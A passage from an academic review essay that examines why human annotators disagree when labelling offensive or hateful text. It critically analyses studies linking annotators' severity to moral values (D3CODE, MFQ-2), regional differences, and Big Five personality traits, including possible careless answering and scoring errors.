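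The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20.0%, which is far lower than coin tosses would be expected to produce. An annotator could get such a low figure by becoming much more or less severe, calling nearly everything hateful in one round and almost nothing hateful in the other, but the figure alone doesn't establish that this happened.

Abercrombie and colleagues measured how consistently annotators repeated single labels, but an annotator's overall severity can stay the same even when single labels change. Suppose two annotators each mark 30 of the 96 texts as hateful in the first round and change 24 labels in the second, so both repeat 75% of their labels. The first changes 12 labels in each direction and again marks 30 texts as hateful, so their severity is unchanged. The second changes all 24 from "not hateful" to "hateful" and ends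 with 54.

Under the Rasch model, we should expect a good deal of inconsistency even if annotators' severity never changes. The annotator who had an 82% chance of marking the borderline text would give it the same label twice only about 70% of the time, if the two labels were independent. An average consistency of 74.5% is therefore compatible with either constant severity or real shifts in it. Comparing separate estimates of each person's severity from the two rounds would help to decide between these explanations. Abercrombie and colleagues published all their labels, so this is possible, though 22 people would give only a rough answer.

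Changing the language made less difference than the researchers expected. Earlier work had found that swear words feel weaker in a second language, which might make annotators more lenient in English. But annotators repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. Eight of the 22 annotators showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers suspect that 96 texts were too few to isolate an effect of language.

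Training may matter more. Abercrombie and colleagues mention a previous project in which closely supervised experts labelled abusive language and agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.89. Close supervision might make annotators more consistent by replacing their own standards with the project's. If so, any influence of personality should be easier to find among lightly instructed annotators, although their labels will also contain more noise.

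### One severity or several

A single severity score implies that someone who is strict about one kind of text is equally strict about others. Researchers can test this by adding a term to the model for particular combinations of annotator and text. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did so with the Berkeley data in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, and found that an annotator's severity depends partly on whom the comment is about. After controlling for how hateful each comment was, they found that annotators rated comments about their own racial group as more hateful.

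These departures from a single severity may be small. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used the same data to test whether White annotators and annotators of colour respond to different wording in comments about people of colour. The two groups did respond differently, but the difference explained only about 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the wording and the average difference between the groups. Both groups gave high ratings to much the same language, such as slurs and comparisons with vermin. However, a comparison of two large groups can miss differences between individuals. If half of each group is strict about slurs and lenient about stereotypes, and the other half is the reverse, the group averages will look alike.

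In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) studied individual annotators, using an existing collection of 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had recorded the moral concerns each tweet expressed. For each moral foundation, such as care or fairness, the annotators could mark a virtue (caring for somebody), a vice (harming somebody) or neither. This task differs from judging offensiveness, but it also depends on how readily a person sees a moral violation in a text.

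The researchers trained a language model to predict each annotator's labels. In the simplest version, the model gives each possible label a score based on the tweet, then adds a fixed number for the annotator. An annotator who often sees harm gets a positive number for that label. Like the Rasch model, this version has one term for the text and another for the person, but the researchers estimated the annotators' numbers separately for each foundation. This let them check whether someone who readily saw harm also readily saw unfairness.

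They compared four annotators who had labelled similar tweets. On care, annotators 5 and 6 both tended to mark harm and to avoid marking the virtue. On fairness, annotator 5 tended to find no concern and marked the virtue less often, while annotator 6 did the reverse. A single leniency score would be misleading for both of them. It would work better for annotators 7 and 8, who tended to choose "neither" on both foundations.

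Four people can't show how common each pattern is, but results for all 23 also suggest that annotators differ by more than a constant amount of leniency. A program that ignored who the annotator was scored 62.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Adding a fixed number for each annotator raised the score to 66.8. A more flexible version, which let each annotator respond differently to the content of a tweet, reached 72.8. If annotators differed only by a constant amount, the flexible version should have scored little higher than the fixed one. However, the annotators labelled different sets of tweets, so some of the improvement may have come from the program learning patterns specific to the topics in each set. The annotators also fell into clusters with few or no tweets in common, so the 23 could not all be placed on one scale through a chain of overlaps,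 as in the Berkeley project.

Overall severity may therefore be the wrong outcome for a personality study to predict, because a trait can have opposite effects on different kinds of text, and these can cancel out.

So some annotators are more lenient than others, but we can't tell why from their labels. An annotator might be severe because they sympathize with the people a comment insults, because they had a strict upbringing, or because they habitually choose the strongest answer on any scale, and the model could give all three the same severity score. The Berkeley team asked its annotators about their demographics and political ideology, but didn't give them a personality or moral questionnaire. The annotators of the moral tweets had completed a moral questionnaire, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to their answers.

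## Moral values: surveys that pair moral questionnaires with labels

To find out whether moral values help make some annotators lenient and others severe, researchers need labels and questionnaire answers from the same people. Datasets that describe their annotators often leave out moral values. D3CODE is one of the exceptions, with scores on all six moral foundations, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement.

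Davani and colleagues used those scores to study why people in different parts of the world disagree about what is offensive. They found a link between annotators' moral values and severity. They also concluded that these values matter far more than where annotators live, but that comparison is much weaker than it sounds.

### How the survey worked

The 4,309 annotators lived in 21 countries, which the researchers grouped into eight regions of 516 to 554 people each: the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore), Latin America, North America, Oceania, the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. The comments were in English, and all the annotators said they read and wrote it well. Fluent English speakers are a minority in many of these countries, so the annotators don't represent the general population, as Davani and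 colleagues acknowledge.

Half of the comments were chosen because they had probably divided earlier annotators. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10%, according to an automatic classifier, expressed some moral sentiment. Each annotator labelled 40 comments, but five were the hidden tests, so 35 counted. Three people from each region labelled every set of 35, so a region couldn't appear lenient just because its annotators had drawn milder comments.

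Half of the annotators received a definition of "extremely offensive" language. The researchers told everyone that offensiveness can depend on context, which the survey didn't provide, and asked for their best assessment.

The annotators answered MFQ-2 after labelling, so the moral questions could not influence the labels, but labelling could influence the moral answers. Someone who has just read three dozen hostile comments may agree more strongly that we should care for people in emotional pain, and this effect may be strongest among those the comments upset most. This could account for part of any link between care and severity.

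### Differences between regions

Annotators in the Arab countries gave the highest labels, averaging 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by those in Latin America at 1.13. Annotators in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest, both averaging 0.80. The gap of 0.39 is equivalent to an annotator rating about 14 of the 35 comments one step higher.

Davani and colleagues tested these differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation that chance would produce. A value near 1 means the groups differ no more than chance would predict. For the eight regions, F was 31.48, and 25 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. F stayed between about 29 and 32 when they controlled for age, gender, socio-economic status or how they had chosen the comments.

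F was 15.22 among annotators who received the definition and 18.95 among those who did not, which suggests that a shared definition brings regions slightly closer together. The researchers don't report whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Both figures are lower than 31.48 partly because each comes from half the annotators. The definition also covered only the top of the scale, so it was little help to annotators deciding between "not offensive at all" and the next step up. With averages around 1, many decisions fell on those low steps.

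With roughly 150,000 labels, even small regional differences are statistically significant, so the share of variation in labels they account for is more informative. In the researchers' multilevel model, regions account for 0.7% of the variation, countries for 2.9% and individual annotators for 39.5%. The other 57% or so comes from the comments themselves, people's reactions to particular comments, and inconsistency.

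The model that produced the 39.5% figure contained no moral scores, so the figure covers everything that made one person's labels higher or lower than another's, including moral values, personality, political attitudes, past experience of abuse, command of English, mood on the day and interpretation of the five-point scale. Moral values could account for most of the 39.5% or almost none of it.

### Do moral values explain the regional differences?

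Davani and colleagues next used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the difference in an outcome between groups occurs through another variable, called the mediator. Here the groups are regions, the outcome is the offensiveness label, and the mediator is a moral score. The analysis has three steps.

1. Check that the outcome differs between the groups. Labels did differ between regions.
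2. Check that the mediator differs between the groups. All six moral scores did.
3. Predict the outcome from the group and the mediator together, and calculate how much of the group difference runs through the mediator.

Suppose the average care score is 4.2 in one region and 4.0 in another, and the first region's offensiveness labels are 0.30 higher on average. Within each region, suppose people who score one point higher on care give labels that are 0.15 higher on average. The difference in care then accounts for 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the gap between regions, and something else must account for the other 0.27.

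The researchers ran this analysis on each annotator's average label, one foundation at a time. The third column of the table below can be calculated from the F values and the number of annotators.

| Foundation | F for differences between regions | Share of the variation in scores that lies between regions | Significant mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.5 | 5% | Yes (−0.034) |
| Equality | 13.4 | 2% | No |
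| Proportionality | 51.2 | 8% | No |
| Authority | 102.3 | 14% | No |
| Loyalty | 158.3 | 21% | No |
| Purity | 203.6 | 25% | Yes (−0.007) |

Only care and purity passed the third step. Loyalty and authority scores differ between regions much more than care scores do, but they didn't account for a significant part of the difference in labels. Davani and colleagues report that regions with higher care and purity scores were more sensitive to offensive language. The minus signs depend on how the model codes the regions and don't mean that care makes people lenient.

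Both effects are small. The care effect is 0.034 of a point, while the most and least severe regions differ by 0.39. This comparison is approximate, because the researchers give a single figure for eight regions without stating which regions it compares. But it suggests that most of the regional difference comes from something other than care.

The word "mediation" also implies a causal chain from region to values to labels, which a survey like this can't establish. The calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the moral score and the labels, but religion plausibly does. A devout upbringing could raise someone's purity score and also teach them that swearing is unacceptable. The analysis would then count the effect of that teaching on the labels as an effect of purity.

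### Personal values and national averages

An annotator in Egypt might have a high care score because Egyptians in general do, or because this person cares more than most Egyptians. To separate the two, Davani and colleagues split each score into two parts:

care score = average for the annotator's country + personal deviation from that average

If the national average is 4.0 and an annotator scores 4.5, the deviation is 0.5. The researchers then estimated how strongly the national average and the deviation each predict the labels, and did the same for purity.

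| | Coefficient for the country average | Coefficient for the personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p = 0.530) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |

Within a country, someone whose care score is one point above the national average gives labels about 0.14 points higher than someone with an average score. For purity, the difference is about 0.05 points.

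Davani and colleagues infer from this table that labels depend mainly on individuals' own values and less on their country's norms, because only the personal coefficients are statistically significant. But the country coefficients are at least as large as the personal ones, nearly twice as large for care and equal for purity. They fall short of significance because the study had over 4,000 individuals but only 21 countries, which leaves the country coefficients very uncertain. A p-value of 0.087 implies that the true country coefficient for care could plausibly lie between about −0.04 and 0.58, a range that includes both zero and four times the personal coefficient. To show that personal values matter more, the researchers would have needed to test the difference between the two coefficients, and they report no such test.

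The exact specification of the model adds a complication. The paper describes a regression on each annotator's *own score* and the country average, but it interprets the first coefficient as the effect of the *deviation*. The coefficient of 0.14 means the same thing in either case, because two people from the same country differ only in their deviations. The country coefficient does not. If the model contained the annotator's own score, then the prediction is:

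label = 0.14 × own score + 0.27 × country average + other terms

Suppose two annotators each have exactly the average score for their country, and the two averages are one point apart. Their own scores and their country averages then both differ by one point, so their predicted labels differ by 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. On this reading, the country effect is about three times the personal effect, and the p-value of 0.087 is for the difference between them. National values would then appear more important, point for point, but the difference would not be statistically significant.

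Personal values probably do explain more of the variation in labels than national averages do, even if a one-point difference in personal scores has a smaller effect. Only about 5% of the variation in care scores lies between regions, and countries are unlikely to add much to that, so people within a country differ far more from one another than national averages do. Nationality is therefore a poor substitute for annotators' values, but this doesn't show that a country's norms have little influence on the people who live there.

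### How much of the variation is due to care

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the 39.5% care explains. The standard deviations that Davani and colleagues report for labels in four of the regions range from 1.19 to 1.48. A typical value of 1.3 gives a variance of about 1.7. The standard deviation of care scores is probably below one point, since most people score high on a scale that ends at 5. Even if it were a full point, care would account for 0.14² ≈ 0.02 of the 1.7, or about 1% of all the variation in labels and 3% of the variation between individuals.

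By this estimate, an annotator's care score explains less than their country of residence, which accounts for 2.9%. The study's main comparison between moral values and geography seems to depend on treating all individual differences as moral. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because measuring care imperfectly with a short questionnaire weakens its apparent effect. The other moral foundations could also add something. But care would have to matter several times more than estimated to explain a large part of why annotators differ.

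A difference of 0.14 can still matter across a whole dataset. An annotator who scores 5 on care will on average give labels 0.28 higher than someone from the same country who scores 3, equivalent to raising about ten of the 35 comments by one step. If a project recruited only people at one end of the care scale, its labels would be noticeably higher or lower as a result.

The evidence for purity is weaker, partly because Davani and colleagues tested each foundation separately. They describe the foundation scores as independent, but in other samples the scores tend to rise and fall together. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) covers 1,282 Norwegians who answered an earlier 30-item questionnaire about the original five foundations. All ten correlations between foundations were positive, ranging from 0.08 (fairness and authority) to 0.67 (loyalty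 and authority). The correlation between care and purity was 0.32.

Even this moderate correlation could produce most of the result for purity. If purity had no influence on labels but were related to care as it is in Norway, a regression on purity alone would still give it a coefficient of about 0.04, because people with high purity scores would also tend to have high care scores. Davani and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.05. The correlation explains very little of the result for care, because purity's coefficient is too small. The 21 countries may differ from Norway, and MFQ-2 is a different questionnaire, so this is only a reason to doubt that purity itself affects labels. A model that included both care and purity would be a better test.

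### Grouping annotators by moral profile

In the paper that introduced D3CODE, Davani and colleagues considered all six foundations at once. They clustered the annotators into six groups with similar moral profiles, without using the annotators' labels or regions. They then measured whether people in the same group agreed about the comments.

The clusters differed most in how much their members agreed with the moral statements overall. Members of cluster 0 agreed most with the statements for every foundation, and came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Members of cluster 3, the smallest, agreed least with the statements for most of the foundations, and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. No cluster coincided with a region, so people in the same part of the world had different moral profiles.

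To measure agreement, the researchers divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everybody else. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a shared perspective that outsiders don't have. The highest ratio, 1.46, belonged to a moral cluster whose members scored low on purity and moderately on everything else. Their agreement with one another was 0.18, compared with 0.12 with outsiders. (All these figures are low, partly because the comments included so many that had divided earlier annotators.)

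None of the other five moral clusters had a ratio significantly above 1. Cluster 3's ratio was 0.75, so its members agreed less with one another than with people outside the cluster. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, although only those for North America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If moral values mattered far more than geography, we would expect the opposite pattern.

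However, this comparison may understate how strongly moral values relate to the labels. The clusters depend on all six foundations equally, while the other analysis linked only care and purity to the labels. Differences in loyalty or proportionality could determine an annotator's cluster without affecting their labels.

Shared labels are also hard to interpret because people with opposite values can choose the same label. In one comment that divided the regions, the writer asks whether growing support in America for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators in the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America and North America called the comment offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. Some of those who objected may have disliked seeing adultery discussed so openly, and others may have disliked the comparison between adultery and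 same-sex marriage.

### Annotators who agree with everything

The annotators who agreed with every kind of moral statement may have held strong moral views of every kind. Alternatively, they may have had a *response style*, a habit of answering any questionnaire in a certain way, such as readily choosing high numbers. Someone with that habit would score high on all six foundations, because MFQ-2 has no reverse-scored statements, and might also choose high numbers when labelling comments. Moral scores would then correlate with severity even if values had no influence on the labels.

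The regional results fit this explanation fairly well. The three regions that supplied most of cluster 0 were among the four that gave higher offensiveness labels, and the three that supplied most of cluster 3 were among the four that gave lower ones. A response style would also produce the positive correlations between all the foundations in the Norwegian data, although real moral concerns could be correlated too.

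Several results count against the explanation that some annotators had a general preference for high numbers. Anyone who chose high numbers indiscriminately should have failed the hidden tests, and the researchers also dropped people who answered all the items similarly. A general preference for high numbers should also have made all six foundations predict the labels about equally well, but only care and purity were significant mediators. *Who and What?*, which analysed the same data with all the foundations in one model, found that care still predicted the labels in each of two random halves of the annotators.

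But a subtler response style could affect care scores in particular. Most people agree with statements about caring for others, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 partly reflects how willing someone is to choose the strongest option. A person who prefers strong options might pass the hidden tests easily and then call a comment "extremely offensive" where others would choose a middle label. That person should also choose "not offensive at all" more often, so researchers could check whether annotators with high care scores used both ends of the scale more than others did. If they used only the upper end more, a preference for strong options would be a poor explanation for their labels.

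Another check is to subtract each annotator's average across the six foundations from their care score. Someone who scores 5 on everything gets 0, while someone who scores 5 on care and 3 on the other five gets about 1.7. If this adjusted score still predicted severity, a general habit of agreeing could not be the reason. However, the adjustment also removes any real tendency to take all six foundations seriously. The published analyses of D3CODE by Davani and colleagues include neither check.

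*Just a strange pic* (2025) used annotators' comments instead of a questionnaire, analysing what they wrote while judging the safety of AI-generated pictures. Annotators tended to give higher harm ratings when their comments expressed concern about care, equality or purity. A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain this, since there were none. But someone who rates a picture as harmful will naturally mention suffering or disgust when explaining the rating, so the comment and the rating may both express the same reaction. The comments are therefore much weaker evidence about lasting values than a separate questionnaire would be.

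### The exceptional results from China

The 176 annotators in China were unusually lenient, with an average label below 0.6, less than half the averages in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, which were all above 1.2. The relation between values and labels was also reversed in the Sinosphere, where annotators with higher care and purity scores gave lower offensiveness labels. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Chinese data.

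They suggest that the leniency may reflect either Chinese norms about language or some peculiarity of the people they recruited. Two thirds of the Chinese annotators were between 30 and 50, compared with at most half in any other country. Fluent English speakers who take online surveys may also be less typical of China than of many other countries.

A third possibility is that some annotators missed how offensive the English insults were. Those in the Sinosphere said they didn't understand about 2% of comments, compared with 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. They probably didn't understand English comments better than Americans and Australians did, so some may have chosen "not offensive at all" when they were unsure. But annotators in Latin America also rarely said they didn't understand, and they were among the most severe, so language can't be the whole explanation.

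The researchers repeated their main analyses without China. The differences between regions remained, and the mediation effects grew from −0.034 to −0.043 for care and from −0.007 to −0.015 for purity. Since they decided to exclude China after seeing the unusual data, the original figures deserve at least as much weight. The effect of care changes little, but the effect of purity roughly doubles when about 4% of the annotators are removed, which is another reason to be cautious about the purity result.

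The comparisons between countries also depend heavily on China. The researchers tested whether annotators are more lenient in countries that are culturally similar to the United States. The relation was not significant across all 21 countries (p = 0.18), but it was without China (p = 0.005). Annotators in more individualistic countries also gave higher offensiveness labels, which is surprising because countries that resemble the United States tend to be individualistic. We can't learn much about national culture from results that conflict or depend on a single country.

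The coefficient of 0.14 is an average across countries. The relation between care scores and severity was strongest in the Arab countries and negative in the Sinosphere, so someone who used care scores to correct for severity would overcorrect some annotators and adjust others in the wrong direction.

### Moral profiles and "cancelling"

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) collected 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities whom people had tried to "cancel", meaning to exclude from public life over something they had allegedly said or done. Unlike D3CODE's annotators, who judged comments without any context, these annotators read a summary of the controversy and watched a short news report before labelling the comments about each celebrity.

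The 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers, all unpaid volunteers. Most were young and 38 were Italian. They decided whether each comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or did neither, and rated it from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). They agreed moderately about whether a comment was an attack or a defence (0.50, where 0 is chance) but much less about whether it was unacceptable (0.22). The annotators often recognised the same intention but judged it differently, as we would expect if people have different thresholds for what is unacceptable.

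The annotators also completed the 30-item moral questionnaire. Lo and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between annotators' scores and their gender, age or role as a student, activist or researcher. The researchers then sorted the annotators by moral profile into two clusters, one of 41 people and one of 16. Those in the smaller cluster scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. This cluster contained 11 of the 34 women, 4 of the 20 men, and 28% of each of the two youngest generations.

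Age and gender were poor predictors of a person's moral profile, at least in this group. The evidence is limited because, with 57 people, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant. The activists may also be an exception, since only 2 of the 17 belonged to the smaller cluster, compared with 11 of the 30 students.

The two clusters gave exactly the same average rating for unacceptability, 2.03. Their averages differed when Lo and colleagues looked at each celebrity separately:

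| Comments about | Cluster of 41 | Cluster of 16 (higher loyalty, authority and purity) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

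The smaller cluster judged comments on Bailey and DeGeneres more severely and comments on the other four more leniently, so the differences cancelled out in the overall average. Lo and colleagues conclude that moral values affect how people judge comments about particular events, rather than making them severe or lenient in general. This fits the idea that one value can have opposite effects on different kinds of text.

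They also conclude that, for particular celebrities, moral profile drives disagreement more than gender does. The averages for unacceptability don't clearly support this. The gap between the moral clusters is larger than the gap between men and women for Lizzo, DeGeneres and Tate, but smaller for Rowling, West and Bailey. Across all six celebrities, women were slightly more severe than men, while the moral clusters didn't differ at all.

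It is also uncertain whether the differences between the clusters are real. Lo and colleagues tested them with a chi-squared test, which treats all the labels as independent. But the nearly 12,000 labels came from only 57 people, 16 of them in the smaller cluster. If two or three of those 16 happened to dislike comments about DeGeneres, the cluster's average would rise, and the test would underestimate the probability of this happening by chance. A multilevel model would probably find fewer significant differences.

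The clusters differed mainly in loyalty, authority and purity, so comparing them reveals little about care, which had the strongest link to severity in D3CODE. The annotators with higher purity scores were no more severe overall, but this is weak evidence against a link between purity and severity. A purity effect as small as the one in D3CODE would change the average rating by only a few hundredths of a point, which could easily go undetected in a study of 57 people.

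## Personality: studies that pair trait questionnaires with hate speech labels

Studies that compare annotators' personality with their labels are much smaller than D3CODE. Five of them had between 40 and 505 participants and used different questionnaires, texts and labels. In the clearest result, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that more agreeable annotators labelled fewer tweets as misogynistic hate speech. This could be because agreeable people are more lenient, but careless answering could also produce the same result.

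### Misogynistic tweets and 109 annotators

Hettiachchi and colleagues recruited 109 annotators in the United States through Mechanical Turk. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate above 95%. Each annotator labelled 30 of the 140 tweets, which related to seven authors, journalists and activists who had agreed to the use of their names.

Annotators first labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". They then labelled 15 different tweets using six options: "not hate speech", threats and violent abuse, sexualised abuse, other objectifying speech, other contemptuous speech, and other hate speech. Next, they completed the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the Moral Identity Questionnaire and the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, in random order. They answered demographic questions last, because answering them first can change how people respond to later tasks.

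The researchers calculated the share of tweets each annotator labelled as any kind of hate speech, and how often each annotator agreed with the expert labels (their accuracy). They then correlated both measures with the questionnaire scores using rank correlations, which compare the order of the annotators instead of their exact scores.

| Scale | Share labelled hateful, phase 1 | Share labelled hateful, phase 2 | Accuracy, phase 1 | Accuracy, phase 2 |
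|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.257 | −0.470 | 0.302 | 0.443 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.220 | −0.484 | 0.175 | 0.381 |
| Openness | −0.158 | −0.326 | 0.111 | 0.338 |
| Neuroticism | 0.123 | 0.283 | −0.083 | −0.154 |
| Extraversion | 0.286 | 0.183 | −0.327 | −0.152 |
| Moral Self | −0.154 | −0.360 | 0.234 | 0.384 |
| Moral Integrity | 0.368 | 0.614 | −0.480 | −0.551 |
| Benevolent sexism | 0.337 | 0.496 | −0.446 | −0.364 |
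| Hostile sexism | 0.117 | 0.125 | −0.271 | −0.057 |

With 109 people, a correlation is statistically significant if it reaches about 0.19 in either direction. Over both phases, agreeableness correlated at −0.435 with the share of hateful labels and at 0.459 with accuracy. The true value of the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.27 and −0.58. At −0.435, agreeableness would account for about 19% of the variation in the share of hateful labels, whereas care scores seem to explain only about 3% of the differences between individuals in D3CODE.

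Conscientious annotators also gave fewer hateful labels (−0.428 overall) and were more accurate (0.350). People who score high on conscientiousness often score high on agreeableness too. Because the researchers tested each scale separately, their results can't show whether agreeableness matters once conscientiousness is taken into account.

Benevolent sexism, the belief that women have certain stereotypical virtues and need protection, was associated with labeling more tweets as hateful (0.477 overall) and with lower accuracy (−0.467). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that people with this attitude are quicker to see a tweet as an attack on women. Hostile sexism had little relation to the number of tweets labeled as hateful.

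Right-leaning annotators also labelled more tweets as hateful than left-leaning ones, which is surprising because earlier research by Sap and colleagues found conservative annotators less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. In the first phase, the 39 left-leaning annotators labelled 29% of tweets as hateful, compared with 42% for the 47 right-leaning ones. In the second phase the figures were 45% and 68%, with 62% for the 23 centrists. Left-leaning annotators were the most accurate in both phases. Conservatives might be more protective of women than of Black people, but the result is odd enough to justify a closer look at how these annotators were answering.

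### Leniency and accuracy

The experts had labelled 36% of the tweets as hateful. The annotators labelled almost the same share, 36%, in the first phase, when they had two options, and 59% in the second, when they had six. The first annotator figure is an average of the paper's figures for men and women, and the second is an average of its figures for the three political groups.

Leniency therefore tended to raise accuracy in the second phase. If two annotators ignored the tweets' content, and one called 40% of them hateful while the other called 80% hateful, the first would agree with the experts more often, on about 53% of tweets compared with 41%. So a lenient annotator could look more accurate without understanding the tweets any better.

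Marking fewer tweets as hateful could improve accuracy less in the first phase, when the average annotator was already about as severe as the experts. Yet agreeableness was related slightly more strongly to accuracy (0.302) than to the share of hateful labels (−0.257). If agreeable annotators were more accurate only because they marked fewer tweets, we would expect the opposite, since marking fewer tweets is itself imperfectly related to accuracy. The difference for agreeableness could be chance, but six of the nine scales show the same pattern in the first phase, with wider gaps for Moral Integrity and benevolent sexism. This suggests that high and low scorers differed in how well they told hateful tweets from other tweets, as well as in how many they marked.

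The annotators' average accuracy in the first phase was only about 64%, the same as for someone who called nothing hateful. The averages imply that they marked about half of the tweets that the experts considered hateful and 28% of the others. In the second phase they marked about three quarters of the hateful tweets, but also half of the others. Hettiachchi and colleagues treat the increase in correctly identified hateful tweets as evidence that detailed instructions and examples help. However, the annotators had become more likely to mark every kind of tweet as hateful, and the gap between the rates for hateful tweets and the rest barely changed.

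### Careless answering

An annotator who clicked at random would label 50% of tweets as hateful in the first phase and 83% in the second, because five of the six options in the second phase were kinds of hate speech. The actual averages were much lower, at 36% and 59%, so careless annotators would have seemed unusually strict, especially in the second phase.

Careless annotators would also have looked less agreeable than careful ones. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3, and agreeing with every statement also gives a middling agreeableness score, but most people describe themselves as kinder and more organised than that. The 40 annotators in *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues) had average scores equivalent to 3.9 for agreeableness and 3.8 for conscientiousness. A mixture of careful annotators and careless ones who apply the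 hateful label more often would therefore produce a negative correlation between agreeableness and hateful labels, even if personality had no influence on anyone's judgement.

Hettiachchi and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which is an inference from their design and averages. It would explain why agreeable and conscientious annotators were both more accurate. If it is right, the correlations should be stronger in the second phase, when random clicking inflated the hateful share more and people had more time to lose interest. They strengthened from −0.257 to −0.470 for agreeableness and from −0.220 to −0.484 for conscientiousness.

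The change between phases is inconclusive, though. In the second phase, annotators varied more in their share of hateful labels, which makes any real influence of personality easier to detect. The paper also reports no test of whether the correlations rose more than they would by chance, and the correlation for extraversion fell.

Other evidence counts against widespread random clicking. The researchers placed two attention checks among the tweets and excluded the nine people who failed at least one. The rest spent about 15 seconds on each tweet, which is long enough to read it. If careful annotators had marked 50% of tweets as hateful in the second phase, more than a quarter of the sample would have had to click at random to raise the average to 59%. A larger number of people who paid attention only some of the time could have had the same effect, and two checks would miss many of them.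 But carelessness should probably have raised hostile sexism scores as well as benevolent sexism scores, and hostile sexism was barely related to the share of hateful labels.

Anyone with the individual labels could separate these explanations using only the first phase. Lenient annotators should mark fewer tweets whether or not the experts called them hateful, while careful annotators should mark fewer only among the tweets the experts did not call hateful. The answer would also affect the researchers' suggestion that projects could use such findings to select annotators, because if carefulness explains the result, a personality questionnaire would be an indirect way to measure attention.

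### The puzzling result for moral integrity

Moral Integrity had the strongest correlations in the study, 0.567 with the share of hateful labels and −0.607 with accuracy. Annotators who cared more about acting on their principles seemed to use the hateful label more often and to be less accurate. Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that annotators must set their own values aside to agree with the experts, and that people with high integrity find this hard.

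The results for the study's other moral scale are hard to reconcile with that argument. Annotators with higher Moral Self scores, for whom moral principles are more important, gave fewer hateful labels and were more accurate. The two scales should not normally show opposite results. When Alabèrnia-Segura and colleagues tested the questionnaire on two groups of young Spaniards, the best statistical model had one general factor underlying both scales. People who scored higher on the whole questionnaire were also more humble and less inclined to manipulate others.

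A scoring error would resolve the contradiction. If many of the integrity statements described bad behaviour and nobody reversed the answers to them, a high score would mean *low* integrity. People with high integrity would then have given fewer hateful labels and been more accurate, like those who scored high on Moral Self, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Hettiachchi and colleagues define the scale in the usual way but don't say how they calculated the scores. Until someone checks the scoring, the result is poor evidence that people with high integrity give more hateful labels.

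Careless answering would also be consistent with the reversed scores. The Spanish participants averaged about 4 out of 5 across the questionnaire, so honest answers to unreversed statements about bad behaviour should be low. People who answered at random would have unusually high scores on those statements, and they would also give many hateful labels.

### Pay, instructions and mood

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine annotators who had not taken part in the main study. Each joined a video call of about 45 minutes, shared their screen and explained their decisions while labelling.

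All nine did this kind of work mainly for money, and most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions. People who commission labels on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they dislike, so one man said that "being subjective is a big no-no". He regarded the idea of hate speech as a disguised attempt at censorship, but would label whatever his employer wanted. A woman said she followed the rules even when she disagreed that a text was hateful. Another man said he would use his own definition of hate speech only if the instructions gave none.

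This suggests that paid annotators' values should matter less when they have detailed instructions and face a real threat of rejection. But the correlations in the main study were mostly stronger in the second phase, which had more detailed categories. If detailed instructions suppressed personal differences, we would expect weaker correlations in that phase, although the six options may have had a larger effect than the instructions.

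Some annotators did rely on their own standards. Several favoured free speech and wanted clear evidence of hatred before applying the label. One woman had learned from previous tasks to reserve it for something close to a call for violence. A man in his sixties marked borderline tweets as hateful because he saw no reason to say things that make people uncomfortable. He felt his long experience on the platform allowed him to use his own standard. These differences in threshold seem to come more from views about speech than from broad traits like agreeableness.

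Mood also influenced the labels. One man said that on a day when he was annoyed by how sensitive everyone was, he might choose "not hate speech". The main study measured everyone only once, so it can't separate moods like this from lasting differences between annotators.

All nine annotators complained about the lack of context, such as who was speaking to whom. One woman looked up unfamiliar phrases on Urban Dictionary, an online guide to slang. Annotators who don't look phrases up may seem lenient because they miss insults, or severe because they assume the worst. A sample of nine is too small to show how common these habits are, and the annotators knew a researcher was watching, which may have led them to emphasize how carefully they followed instructions.

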